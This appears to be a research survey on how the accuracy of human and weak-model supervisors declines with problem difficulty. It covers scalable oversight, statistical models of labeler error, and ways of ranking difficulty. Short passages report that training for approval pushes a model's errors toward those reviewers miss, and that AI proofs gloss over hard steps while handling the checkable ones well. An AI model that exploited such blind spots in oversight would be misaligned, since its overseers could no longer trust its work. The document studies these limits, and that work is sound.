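# Measuring how human and weak-model labeling accuracy falls as problems get harder

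## Supervisors, labels and the question of how error grows

In machine learning, a label is an answer attached to an example so that a model can learn from it or be checked against it. It may be a number, a choice among options, a worked solution, or a verdict of "right" or "wrong" on a model's output. The supervisor is the person or model who supplies the labels. Supervisors make more mistakes as problems get harder. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that experts correctly answer 89.8% of questions on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. They treat this as a basic obstacle to training, because hard data is "by definition difficult to label correctly". Scalable oversight is the wider problem of giving a model good feedback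 when its outputs are hard to assess.

### From sums to research proofs

Suppose a teacher's assistant marks homework, and a model learns from her marks. She can mark two-digit sums at a glance and gets perhaps one in several hundred wrong. She has to work through algebra problems, and now and then she misses a dropped sign or marks a valid method wrong because the textbook uses a different one. When she gets a twelve-page proof about stochastic differential equations, she can confirm that the arithmetic on page three is correct, but she judges the rest by whether it reads like a proof.

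A human grader can label simple arithmetic almost perfectly, but current models already get those problems right, so the labels teach them almost nothing. To get better at research mathematics by learning from labels, a model has to train on labels for research mathematics or carry over what it learned from easier problems.

Replacing the assistant with specialists helps, though less than one might hope. First Proof is a project that gives AI systems unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's June round, in which thirty experts marked 39 solutions, with two or three referees per solution, on a four-grade scale from "essentially flawless" to reject. Some referees had to ask how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors' test was whether the referee would trust a competent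 colleague's repair without checking it again. The referees also repeatedly noticed that the AI solutions handled routine steps meticulously but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". This pattern is especially bad for the assistant, because the steps she can check are the ones the AI handles well.

Specialists get verdicts wrong too. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it initially thought its model's proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after outside commentary. Experts also disagreed about whether one of Google DeepMind's proofs from the first round of First Proof was valid, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

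Mathematics can avoid this problem by having a computer check the proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) compares two cases. Referees worked for years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture and were still only "99% certain" of it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Lean's community certified it within about a day. Labels of this kind do not get less reliable as problems get harder, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant, and much of the work that needs supervising has no formal statement.

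### Scoring the supervisor

Labeling accuracy is the share of a supervisor's labels that match the correct answer. In practice, experimenters have only an answer key, the answers they treat as correct, and the key may contain errors. First Proof's key consisted of proofs by the mathematicians who contributed the problems. Another expert refereed each proof, and some needed revision. So when a supervisor and a key disagree about a very hard problem, it isn't obvious which is wrong.

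An accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing. Chance is 25% on questions with four options and practically zero on word problems where the solver must write a number. A supervisor who scores 40% is below chance on yes/no questions with evenly balanced answers, but the same score on four-option questions shows some knowledge.

Experts are slow and expensive, so many experiments replace the human labeler with a weak model, one less capable than the model it labels for. A weak model can label thousands of questions whose answers the experimenters already know, which makes its errors easy to count. Whether those errors resemble a person's is a separate and important question.

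### Producing, choosing and verifying

"Labeling" covers several jobs, and the assistant's accuracy need not fall at the same rate in all of them.

A supervisor might have to produce the answer herself. This is the most demanding job, and a single right-or-wrong score loses the most information here, because a long solution can fail in one line or in every line. In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) trained a small model on solutions to hard mathematics problems after replacing 90% of the solutions with ones that reached the wrong final answer. It still did better on hard tests than the same model trained on flawless solutions to easier sub-problems. The share of faulty steps mattered more than the share of wrong final answers. Two supervising models both got around 90% of final answers wrong, so their labeling accuracy was about the same by that measure, but training on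 the solutions with more faulty steps led to 12% lower accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

Choosing among options is easier because partial knowledge helps. Someone who cannot solve a problem may still see that two of the four answers are absurd. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) extends this idea by using labels that only rule out an option, for questions too broad for any single expert to verify the whole answer. But a list of options can include a very tempting wrong answer, which many people will then pick.

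Verification, or judging whether a proposed answer is correct, is often easier for people than producing one. Finding the two large prime factors of a number may take years, but multiplying them to check the answer takes seconds. Much of current training depends on this gap. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of training on human judgments of model outputs, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) accept that judging is usually easier than demonstrating, but they list poor evaluation of difficult tasks among the method's fundamental limits. In one experiment they cite, people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Checking correct work can also be slow. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that some correct First Proof solutions were so strange or clunky that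 a mathematician needed hours to decipher them.

Verifiers can also make two kinds of error, approving a bad answer or rejecting a good one, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between them. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system of Nemotron models that reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing many proofs and having the models vote on each. On a test set of 300 proofs, a rule that required all 16 votes approved 1.1% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. When the rule required only 12 votes, these figures were 25.4% and 30.9%. If half the proofs were correct, the strict rule would label about 59% of them accurately and the loose rule about 72%. The developers still chose the strict rule, because wrongly approving a proof ended the search for a solution, while wrongly rejecting one only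 delayed it.

A referee's measured accuracy also depends on the proportion of correct answers in the set. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in First Proof's October round, GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten problems correct and the academic system ProofCouncil got nine. A referee who approved every ProofCouncil proof without reading it would have been 90% accurate.

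### Stopping at algebra

If people can't reliably grade research proofs, one option is to train a model only on problems they can label reliably, such as algebra, and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) gives the example of practising on three-step plans and then facing five-step plans, and in its experiments nearly every training method helped on harder cases. Hase and colleagues also got encouraging results, though with models that are now old: easy data usually recovered 70–100% of the improvement that hard data gave on hard questions. But when Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted six question sets into ten levels of difficulty each, in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, they found that the benefit shrank as the gap between training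 and test levels widened, and that training sometimes left the model worse than before. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model trained on the easiest of five levels scored 97.5% there and 32.5% on the hardest, although part of that drop must reflect the difficulty of the problems themselves. All of these experiments had an answer key for the hard questions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that if nobody can evaluate performance on the real task, nobody can directly measure whether the skill carried over. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built test sets that mimic some of the conditions they expect on such tasks, for instance by adding features that stand out to a model more than truth does, and found that no technique they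 tried was reliable on them.

Whether the hope is reasonable depends partly on what changes between the easy problems and the hard ones. In covariate shift, the mix of problems changes but the relation between problem and label stays the same. If the assistant's class moves from two-digit sums to six-digit sums, the problems look different but addition works as before. In concept shift, the relation itself changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a news article that may count as local news for one newspaper and world news for another, depending on where each is based.

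Moving from easy to hard mathematics would be only covariate shift if the labels were always correct, because the truth about a problem does not depend on how hard people find it. But the model learns from the supervisor's marks, and what those marks mean can change with difficulty. On sums, a tick from the assistant means that the answer is correct. On research proofs, it may mean that the proof looks professional, and if wrong proofs that look professional usually get ticks, the relation between problem and label has changed. This change is hard to measure, because the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined where the two sets of inputs do not overlap, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows.

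### How fast accuracy falls, and what kind of error remains

As problems get harder, a supervisor's accuracy may fall smoothly or drop sharply at a threshold, and in either case the errors may be random or systematic. Pooling many labels tends to recover the correct answer when errors vary randomly between labelers or attempts, but systematic errors repeat, so the most common label is wrong on some problems.

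Labeling accuracy alone doesn't show whether errors are scattered or shared. Suppose 40% of labelers get a four-option question right. If the rest split evenly among the wrong options, each gets 20% and the correct answer wins the vote. If 50% of labelers choose the same wrong option, that option wins, and asking more people only makes the result look more reliable.

A smooth decline in accuracy can therefore end in systematic error. Suppose labelers' accuracy on yes/no questions falls by ten points with each step in difficulty, from 80% to 40%. A majority vote of 101 independent labelers is right about 98% of the time when each has a 60% chance of being right, but about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance. An abrupt decline can also occur without systematic error. An assistant who meets unfamiliar notation might drop from 90% to 35% on four-option questions between one chapter and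 the next. If her mistakes and her colleagues' are scattered across the wrong options, the most common answer in a large enough group will still be right.

There are reasons to expect shared mistakes on hard material. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI systems share training data and often weights, and that human reviewers share biases. They add that training a model to win approval concentrates its remaining errors among the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Such training would make verification errors more systematic even if the reviewers got no worse.

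The olympiad system's panel made both kinds of error. In the test set, one version of the model approved eight incorrect proofs. A second version rejected six of them, so those errors did not repeat and pooling removed them. The other two proofs passed all 24 judgments from three versions of the model. One of these had only a minor formal gap, but the other was worthless, and an explicit counterexample refuted its conclusion.

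At the olympiad, the system's own verifiers and a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each put its total at roughly 32 points, while the official score was 30. The entire difference came from problems 3 and 6, traditionally the hardest of each day, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* attributes it to a "shared blind spot" in model-based verification. Two problems are weak evidence about the effect of difficulty, particularly since the other four proofs earned full marks and so had no mistakes for the verifiers to miss. The result still casts some doubt on the 300-proof test, because the same jury produced its answer key. Any flawed proof that fooled both the panel and the jury was counted as a correct proof.

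## Statistical models of labeler error and difficulty

The oldest models of how accuracy falls with difficulty come from item response theory, which was developed for school and intelligence testing. The theory gives the probability that a person answers a test question (an "item") correctly as a function of the person's ability and the item's difficulty. The same equations apply to a supervisor who labels problems. Statisticians developed separate models for pooling labels when the correct answers are unknown, and these are more directly relevant to whether labelers make the same mistakes.

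### Ability, difficulty and slope

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch, in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, works with betting odds. He takes the odds of a correct answer to be the product of two numbers, the person's ability and the item's easiness. To turn odds into a probability, one divides them by one plus themselves:

probability correct = (ability × easiness) / (1 + ability × easiness)

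Suppose the teacher's assistant has an ability of 3 on this scale. On an item of easiness 1, her odds of being right are 3 to 1, so she is right 75% of the time. She is right 50% of the time on an item of easiness 1/3 and 25% of the time on an item of easiness 1/9. A colleague with an ability of 1 is right 50%, 25% and 10% of the time on the same three items.

Later work mostly uses the logarithms of these numbers. If "ability" now stands for the logarithm of the old ability, and "difficulty" for minus the logarithm of easiness, the formula becomes

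probability correct = 1 / (1 + exp(-(ability - difficulty)))

This is an S-shaped curve. It passes through 50% where ability equals difficulty and flattens toward 100% on easy items and 0% on hard ones.

The multiplication rule makes it possible to compare two items without knowing anyone's ability, though Rasch admits that it may seem "rather bold, possibly even artificial". Among people who got exactly one of the two items right, the chance of getting only the first right is proportional to ability times the first item's easiness. The chance of getting only the second right is proportional to ability times the second item's easiness, so ability cancels in the ratio of the two chances. If the first item is twice as easy as the second, two thirds of these people should have got the first one right, whatever their ability.

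The model can therefore be checked by splitting people into groups, for example by schooling, and seeing whether the ratio stays the same. If novices find problem A harder than problem B while specialists find the reverse, no single difficulty ranking or accuracy curve fits both groups. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, ran a similar check on a related model of children's mistakes in reading aloud. He grouped the children by their total number of misreadings and found that the relative difficulty of the texts did not change with reading ability.

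Rasch's curves all have the same slope. Birnbaum's *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968) describes a two-parameter model in which each item has its own slope, a:

probability correct = 1 / (1 + exp(-a(ability - difficulty)))

Birnbaum had some evidence that slopes differ between items. In a sample of 3,805 people across five language tests, the correlation between success on an item and total score varied from item to item at least five times as much as sampling error would explain. When an item's slope is steep, a small difference in ability separates people who almost always succeed from people who almost always fail. As the slope grows without limit, the curve becomes a step, with accuracy at zero for abilities below the item's difficulty and 100% for abilities above it. No experiment can distinguish a sharp threshold of this kind from a steep enough slope.

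The ability scale is partly a convention. Birnbaum points out that an analyst can make any rising curve fit a single item by stretching or squeezing the scale, and testing that choice requires a second item on the same scale. A difficulty scale can be stretched in the same way, so if accuracy drops sharply between contest levels 3 and 4, those levels may simply be far apart on the scale. A score below chance, however, means the same thing on every scale, because respacing the levels cannot raise it above chance.

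### The guessing floor

On multiple-choice questions people are sometimes right by luck. Birnbaum handles this with a simple story in which a person either knows the answer, with a probability that follows the S-shaped curve, or guesses and is right with probability c. She is wrong only if she doesn't know the answer and her guess also misses. The probability of that is (1 - c) times the probability that she doesn't know. Subtracting it from one gives

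accuracy = c + (1 - c) / (1 + exp(-a(ability - difficulty)))

With four options, c is 0.25. If the slope is 1, a labeler of ability 0 knows the answer 88% of the time at difficulty -2, so her accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.88, or 91%. At difficulty 0 she knows it half the time and scores 62.5%. At difficulty 2 she knows it 12% of the time and scores 34%. Her accuracy falls to 26% at difficulty 4 and approaches 25% as difficulty increases further.

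Her accuracy never falls all the way to c, because the second term of the formula is always positive. On a yes/no question, where c is 0.5, this is enough to guarantee that the correct answer wins if enough labelers vote. With four options, the guarantee also depends on how people guess. If the 88% of labelers who don't know the answer at difficulty 2 guess evenly, each option gets 22% of the vote. The correct option also gets the 12% who do know, so it leads each rival by 34% to 22%. With even guessing, this lead shrinks as problems get harder but never disappears.

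The model assumes that more ability always raises accuracy, which rules out systematic error. People who half-understand a question pick the answer their partial understanding suggests rather than guessing at random. If the question contains a trap, they may do worse than people who understand nothing, which the model does not allow.

Birnbaum notes that the formula can describe data well even if the guessing assumption is false. An analyst can therefore estimate c from the data. If the estimate for a four-option item were 15%, the weakest labelers would be scoring below chance, which would be good evidence that some wrong option attracts them. An analyst who fixes c at 25% will see only that the curve fits badly where the item is hardest for labelers.

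### Confusion matrices

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers, unlike on a test, where the test-maker knows them. They were concerned with patient records, where several observers may record different things.

Their model gives each labeler a table, now usually called a confusion matrix, with one row for each true answer and one column for each label she might give. Suppose the assistant sorts proofs into "correct", "fixable" and "wrong". Her row for wrong proofs might show that she labels 20% of them "correct", 50% "fixable" and 30% "wrong". If her colleagues have similar rows, the most common label for a wrong proof is "fixable". So the model does allow one kind of systematic error, where everyone may mistake one category for another.

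*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule for combining labels once each labeler's table of error probabilities is known. For each possible answer, the rule multiplies how common that answer is by the probability that each labeler would give the label they gave if that answer were true. It then chooses the answer with the largest product. Suppose one labeler is right 90% of the time and says yes, while two others are right 60% of the time and say no. If yes and no are equally common, that factor cancels, leaving 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for yes and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for no, so the probability of yes is 80%. A majority vote would choose no because it treats all three labelers as equally reliable.

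Without an answer key, the tables of labeler error rates have to be estimated from the labels themselves. The procedure starts with provisional answers, measures each labeler against them, uses the resulting error rates to revise the answers, and repeats until nothing changes. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that this often produces error probabilities of exactly zero or one, which are implausible for a human rater. Their software makes the estimates less extreme by using a weak prior that raters are right 60% of the time, equivalent to about eight imaginary ratings for each true category.

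An analyst has to assume that labelers are mostly right, or bring in some answers from outside, because they cannot tell from yes/no labels alone whether most of the labels are wrong. Swapping every true answer, and swapping the rows of every labeler's confusion matrix to match, leaves the labels exactly as probable as before. A crowd that is right 70% of the time therefore produces the same data as a crowd that is wrong 70% of the time.

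The tables also don't account for difficulty. In the model, every wrong proof is equally likely to fool the assistant, and once the true answer is fixed, one labeler's mistake makes another's no more likely. These assumptions fail when some problems are harder than others. If labelers are right 95% of the time on half the problems and 55% of the time on the rest, each has an overall accuracy of 75%. The model then predicts that two labelers will both be wrong on about 6% of problems, but the actual figure is about 10%.

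### GLAD

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, put difficulty back in. Their model is called GLAD, short for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties", and they describe it as a version of item response theory for cases where the correct answers are unknown. For a question with two possible labels,

probability correct = 1 / (1 + exp(-expertise × easiness))

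Item response theory subtracts a problem's difficulty from a labeler's ability, whereas GLAD multiplies the labeler's expertise by the problem's easiness, which is always positive and equals one divided by difficulty. Under GLAD, every labeler's accuracy therefore approaches 50% as problems get harder. A labeler with expertise 2 is right 95% of the time at easiness 1.5, 73% at 0.5, and 52% at 0.05.

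GLAD allows accuracy below 50% only for a labeler with negative expertise. Whitehill and colleagues use this to describe people who are malicious, or who have misunderstood the instructions and consistently swap the two labels. With expertise -2, such a person is right 5% of the time on the easiest of those three problems, 27% on the next and 48% on the hardest, and so does the most damage on easy problems and becomes harmless on difficult ones. With research proofs, the worry is instead that competent people label easy cases well but make the same mistakes on hard ones. GLAD cannot represent this pattern. If 70% of competent labelers choose the same wrong answer, it will normally infer that the answer is right. An analyst can supply the answers she already knows, but even then GLAD cannot give a competent labeler an accuracy below 50%.

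Modeling difficulty helps when the model's assumptions hold. In one simulation, fifty labelers judged 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. All the labelers got the easy images right. On the hard ones, good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Majority voting mislabeled 11.2% of the images, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. The paper reporting the simulation gives the ratio of good to bad labelers as 25 to 1, but this must be a slip. A majority vote would almost never be wrong with 48 good labelers out of fifty, but would mislabel about 10% of the images with 48 bad ones.

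The gain was smaller with real labels. Twenty online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, and two certified experts supplied the reference answers. GLAD matched the experts on 78% of the photographs, and majority voting matched them on 72%. Answering "not genuine" every time would have scored 64%. Each photograph had about 22 labels. If errors were independent and every photograph were equally hard, a majority vote over that many labels would score 72% only if each label had about a 56% chance of being right. Either the workers were barely better than chance, or they shared mistakes that voting could not remove. The experts may also have been wrong on some photographs, since the task is hard even for them.

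### Easy cases and coin flips

*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, by Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, proposes a simpler model with only two kinds of problem. All annotators agree on easy cases, and on hard cases each annotator independently flips a coin to choose a label.

If annotators agree on easy items and guess on hard ones as if flipping a fair coin, they will agree on some hard items by chance. Suppose two people label 1,000 items and disagree on 100. Two fair coins match half the time, so about another 100 hard items should be among the 900 agreements. With 95% confidence, the number could be as high as 125, or about 14% of the agreed items. Adding annotators exposes more of the hard items, because five fair coins all match only one time in sixteen. If five people all agree on 660 of 1,000 items, only about 23 of those agreements should be due to chance, even though standard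 agreement coefficients would rate the whole set as poor.

"Easy" here means that people agree, whether or not they are right. A problem on which everyone gives the same wrong answer therefore counts as easy, and a set built from unanimous labels will include it.

*Learning with Annotation Noise* (Beigman and Beigman Klebanov, 2009) models each annotator's label on a hard case as a coin flip, weighted toward the labels that annotator tends to prefer. The paper contrasts this with the usual machine-learning assumption that mistakes are slips of attention spread evenly over the data. Errors on hard cases largely cancel if annotators' preferences differ, but become systematic if they share the same preferences. Suppose each annotator on a panel independently has a 70% chance of accepting a proof they cannot follow, whether it is right or wrong. A majority will then usually accept a wrong proof,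 and a larger panel will do so more reliably.

Some evidence suggests that people do behave like this. When annotators reviewed their own markings of metaphors after four to eight weeks, they retracted some of them. *Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2010) later tested the idea on 800 pairs of sentences. In total, 441 online workers judged whether the first sentence implied the second, with twenty labels per pair. A model with two types of pair, each with its own probability of a "yes", fitted the counts of yes votes poorly. Its measure of misfit was 73.7, and anything above 14.1 counts as a failure. Allowing worker quality to vary did not make the two-type model fit. A model with three types fitted well. Workers said yes 20% of the time on 343 pairs, 89% on 298 pairs, and 55% on the remaining 159, so their answers were close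 to a coin flip on a fifth of the data.

The test shows that problems differ in difficulty, but it is weak evidence for a sharp boundary between easy and hard. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman stopped at three types once the model fit well, and never compared it with a model in which difficulty varies continuously. Labeling was also imperfect on their easy types. The fit also depended on who did the labeling. They collected the labels in two batches with identical instructions, and a model that fitted one batch failed on the other until they shuffled the two together.

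The same data suggest that there were few pairs on which most workers confidently agreed on a wrong answer. If the experts' answers split evenly on the 159 coin-flip pairs, a majority vote should disagree with the experts on about half of them, or 10% of the whole set. The actual disagreement over the whole set was 7.5% in one half of the labels and 9.2% in the other, so the coin-flip pairs alone could account for it. But the set's creators had already thrown out about 400 other pairs, partly because experts disagreed about them, so the worst cases were probably missing.

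### Sharp thresholds behind a smooth average

Birnbaum defines the probability of a correct answer for "a randomly selected examinee of given ability". This definition allows two interpretations, whose history Holland (1990) discusses. In one, each examinee is a "stochastic subject" whose own answers vary by chance. In the other, some examinees know the answer and others don't, so chance enters only through which examinee is sampled.

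A group's average accuracy can decline gradually even when each labeler has a sharp threshold, which matters for anyone looking for thresholds. Suppose four labelers each know the answer to every question up to a personal difficulty limit and guess among four options beyond it, so that each one's accuracy drops from 100% to 25% at that limit. If their limits are -1.5, -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, their average accuracy at difficulties -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2 is 100%, 81%, 62.5%, 44% and 25%.

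With many people, the match can be exact. The group's accuracy at a given difficulty is 25% plus 75% of the share of people whose limits are higher. If the limits follow a logistic distribution (roughly bell-shaped) centred on 0 with a scale of 1, that share is 1/(1 + exp(difficulty)). The group's curve is then identical to the one computed above for a single labeler whose accuracy declines smoothly, with 91%, 62.5% and 34% at difficulties -2, 0 and 2. The two situations therefore cannot be distinguished from average accuracy alone, however much data is collected.

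A rough difficulty measure has the same effect on one person's measured accuracy. If contest levels misplace some problems, accuracy will seem to fall gradually even for a labeler with a perfectly sharp limit.

Averaging labelers' accuracy curves can make sudden drops look gradual, but not the reverse, because an average of gradual curves is never steeper than the steepest of them. If a group's accuracy drops suddenly across closely spaced levels of difficulty, that is good evidence that many labelers reach their limits at about the same difficulty. We can infer very little about individual labelers from a smooth decline in the group's accuracy.

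### Asking the same person twice

Having labelers attempt the same problem twice can show whether they all sometimes fail or some of them always fail, which average accuracy can't distinguish. Suppose half of the labelers solve a problem, and they write in their own answers, so lucky guesses hardly matter. If each labeler has an even chance on every attempt, then over two attempts a quarter will be right twice, a quarter wrong twice, and half right once. If instead half can always solve it and the other half never can, each labeler will get the same result both times.

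To test whether a labeler has a difficulty threshold, an experimenter has to give her many different problems at each level of difficulty. Consistent results on one problem aren't enough, because she may happen to know that problem and not others that are equally hard. If she has a threshold, she will get nearly all the problems right at one level and almost none at the next. If her accuracy declines gradually, she will get about half right at some levels in between.

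*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a label into three parts, which come from the problem, the annotator and the occasion. In one example, two annotators each label the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures twice. One marks it true both times and the other marks it false both times, which points to a lasting difference between them. When a single annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true on one occasion and false on another, the error comes from the occasion. Error that comes from the problem shows up across different annotators as well as across repeats, so repeat labels from one annotator cannot detect it.

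*Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (Pandey, Purohit and colleagues, 2022) uses an older distinction from psychology between mistakes, which come from missing or wrong knowledge, and slips, which happen although the person knows better. The two look identical in a single label, but a mistake should repeat until somebody teaches the labeler otherwise, whereas a slip usually won't. Slips can depend on item order, however, because people tend to reuse a label they have just been giving, so a second round should present the items in a different order.

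Memory is the main obstacle to having one person label the same problem repeatedly. Rasch observed that a person in a perception experiment can judge the same stimulus many times, but that people who take an intelligence test twice usually do somewhat better the second time, and would recognise the questions after a few more rounds. Waiting several weeks between rounds helps. Weak models avoid this problem because each run can start without memory of the last.

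### Fitting a break

To test for a threshold in an accuracy curve, an analyst can fit a smooth curve, then fit the same curve with a sudden drop added, and see which predicts better. The comparison should use labels used in neither fit, because the analyst will naturally place the drop at the largest gap in the data, and the curve with the drop will always fit those data at least as well as the smooth one. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman took this precaution with their types of sentence pair, estimating the three-type model on ten labels per pair and checking it against the other ten.

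Thresholds are hard to establish with small samples. At around 50% accuracy, 100 labels per level give a standard error of 5 percentage points, or about 7 points for the difference between two levels. Accuracy can also fall steeply without a threshold, as in the smooth four-option curve above, which loses 18 points between difficulties -0.5 and 0.5. A fall of 20 points between neighbouring contest levels could therefore reflect either a threshold or a smooth decline. An experimenter needs many closely spaced levels, with several hundred labels at each, to tell the two apart.

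### Larger panels

Adding labelers shows whether errors are random or systematic. Suppose nine labelers independently answer a question with two possible answers. Their majority vote is right 73% of the time if each labeler is right 60% of the time, and 27% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. With 25 labelers, these figures become 85% and 15%.

An experimenter has to compare panel sizes on each problem, or at least at each difficulty level, because an overall average can mislead. Suppose labelers average 60% accuracy on a set of problems, with 90% on half of them and 30% on the other half. A majority vote of nine labelers is right almost every time on the first half and 10% of the time on the second, for an average of 55%. The panel does worse than a single labeler, even though a single labeler's average is above chance. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 50%, because it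 gets nearly every problem right in the first half and nearly every problem wrong in the second.

These calculations are unreliable when labelers' errors aren't independent. Nine labelers who learned from the same misleading textbook may be equivalent to only one or two independent labelers, so taking their majority vote will improve accuracy less than calculated. If a panel's accuracy stops improving well short of 100% as labelers are added, the labelers might be copying each other's reasoning, or some problems might mislead nearly everyone. To tell these apart, the experimenter can recruit labelers with a different background. If the errors came from the textbook, the new labelers won't repeat them.

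### Where the wrong answers go

With more than two options, the experimenter also has to count the votes for each wrong answer. If 34% of labelers answer a four-option question correctly and 22% choose each wrong answer, the correct answer leads by 12 percentage points. If the wrong answers instead get 40%, 13%, and 13%, the most popular wrong answer leads the correct one by 6 points.

Random guessing spreads wrong answers evenly across the wrong options, so a test for concentration checks whether the split is more uneven than chance allows. This is easy with 100 labelers. If 66 of them are wrong and guessing at random, about 22 should land on each wrong option. The chi-squared statistic, the standard measure of the mismatch between observed and expected counts, is 22 for a split of 40/13/13, and anything above 6 would be surprising if the labelers were guessing at random.

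Showing that the wrong answer is more common than the right one takes far more labels. If 40% of labelers choose the wrong answer and 34% choose the right one, an experimenter needs about 800 labelers on that one question for the gap to reach two standard errors. In practice, she would pool many questions of similar difficulty and count how often the most common answer is wrong. Errors can concentrate on one wrong answer without being systematic. In a 50/30/10/10 split, for example, 30% of labelers choose the same wrong answer, but 50% choose the right one.

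All of this requires knowing which option is correct. If the answer key had come from a vote, the wrong option with 40% would have become the key, and the people who chose it would have been scored as the accurate ones.

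## Ways of ranking problems by difficulty

The statistical models above treat difficulty as a hidden number, but to draw an accuracy curve, an experimenter has to rank problems by something observable. Hase and colleagues list five things people mean when they call a problem hard. It may require special training, or it may take a long time. Solvers may finish it and still doubt their answer. Equally qualified people may disagree about the answer while accepting that there is one. Or experts may know a reliable method that is expensive, such as running an experiment. A problem can be hard in one of these ways and easy in another. For example, adding up forty prices needs no training, but it takes minutes and is easy to get wrong.

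### Levels, ratings and features

School level is easy to get because it usually comes with the question. Hase and colleagues used grades 3 to 8 for ARC, a set of school science questions, and high school versus college for MMLU. A grade shows when a curriculum introduces a topic to the average pupil. It doesn't capture differences in difficulty within a grade, so a college question that asks for a definition ranks above the hardest high-school mechanics problem. Contest levels, such as the five in the MATH set, have a similar weakness.

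Ratings take up experts' time. GPQA's difficulty scores average two expert validators' ratings on a four-point scale, as Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) note in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, a collection of six problem sets with numerical difficulty scores. Raters are also guessing how hard other people will find a problem, and a rater who finds a step obvious may not notice that beginners get stuck on it. Some material is also hard to rate. When Ding and colleagues asked people which of two problems was harder, many said they could not easily rank science or common-sense questions, though they had no such trouble with arithmetic word problems.

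Asking a language model for the rating is cheaper but unreliable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had 21 models rate the difficulty of questions from four exams and compared the ratings with real students' results. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and -1 for reversed ones. The average correlation was 0.28, and the best model reached 0.44.

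An experimenter can also rank problems by their features, which are easy to measure and unaffected by labelers' errors. She can count the digits carried in a sum (none in 52 + 37, two in 58 + 67) or the letters in an anagram, and generate as many problems as she likes at each level. Five different letters have 120 orderings, and eight have 40,320. But these counts only measure difficulty for someone who uses the method they assume. Most people will see "computer" in COMPUTRE at once and may never find "calyx" in XLCAY, because familiarity matters more than the number of orderings.

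Outside such puzzles, the features of a question are inconsistent predictors of its difficulty. Kordi and colleagues estimated how difficult questions were for language models from the failures of thousands of models, and compared several features with these estimates. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but at -0.08 on MATH. Answer length correlated with it at 0.56 on MATH and -0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

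### The share of solvers who fail

The failure rate is the most suitable measure for an accuracy curve because it counts errors directly, but it can be very expensive. Li and colleagues used medical licensing questions that had each been given to more than 300 medical students. With 300 students and a true success rate of 70%, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, which is small enough to rank most questions fairly well.

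Some problems can be ranked using existing records of people's attempts at them. Ding and colleagues collected published success rates from American mathematics contests, and player records from the programming site Codeforces and the chess site Lichess. They rated the programming and chess problems with a system designed for games, treating each problem as a player. A problem wins when somebody fails to solve it, and its rating rises more when that person is a stronger player.

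A raw failure rate depends on who attempted the problem. If half the entrants fail a question in an invitational contest, it is probably much harder than a question that half the entrants fail in an open contest. The rate also doesn't show why people failed. They may have run out of time or misread an ambiguous question, or the answer key may be wrong.

### When labelers' own errors define difficulty

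An experimenter who ranks problems by her labelers' errors and then plots the same labelers' accuracy against that ranking is certain to find a decline. Suppose five labelers answer 1,000 yes/no problems that are all equally hard, and each labeler has a 70% chance of being right on every one. By chance, at most two of the five will be right on about 163 problems. If the experimenter calls these the hard problems, her labelers' accuracy on them is 36%, which looks like systematic error because guessing would give 50%. Both the decline and the apparent systematic error come from how she ranked the problems.

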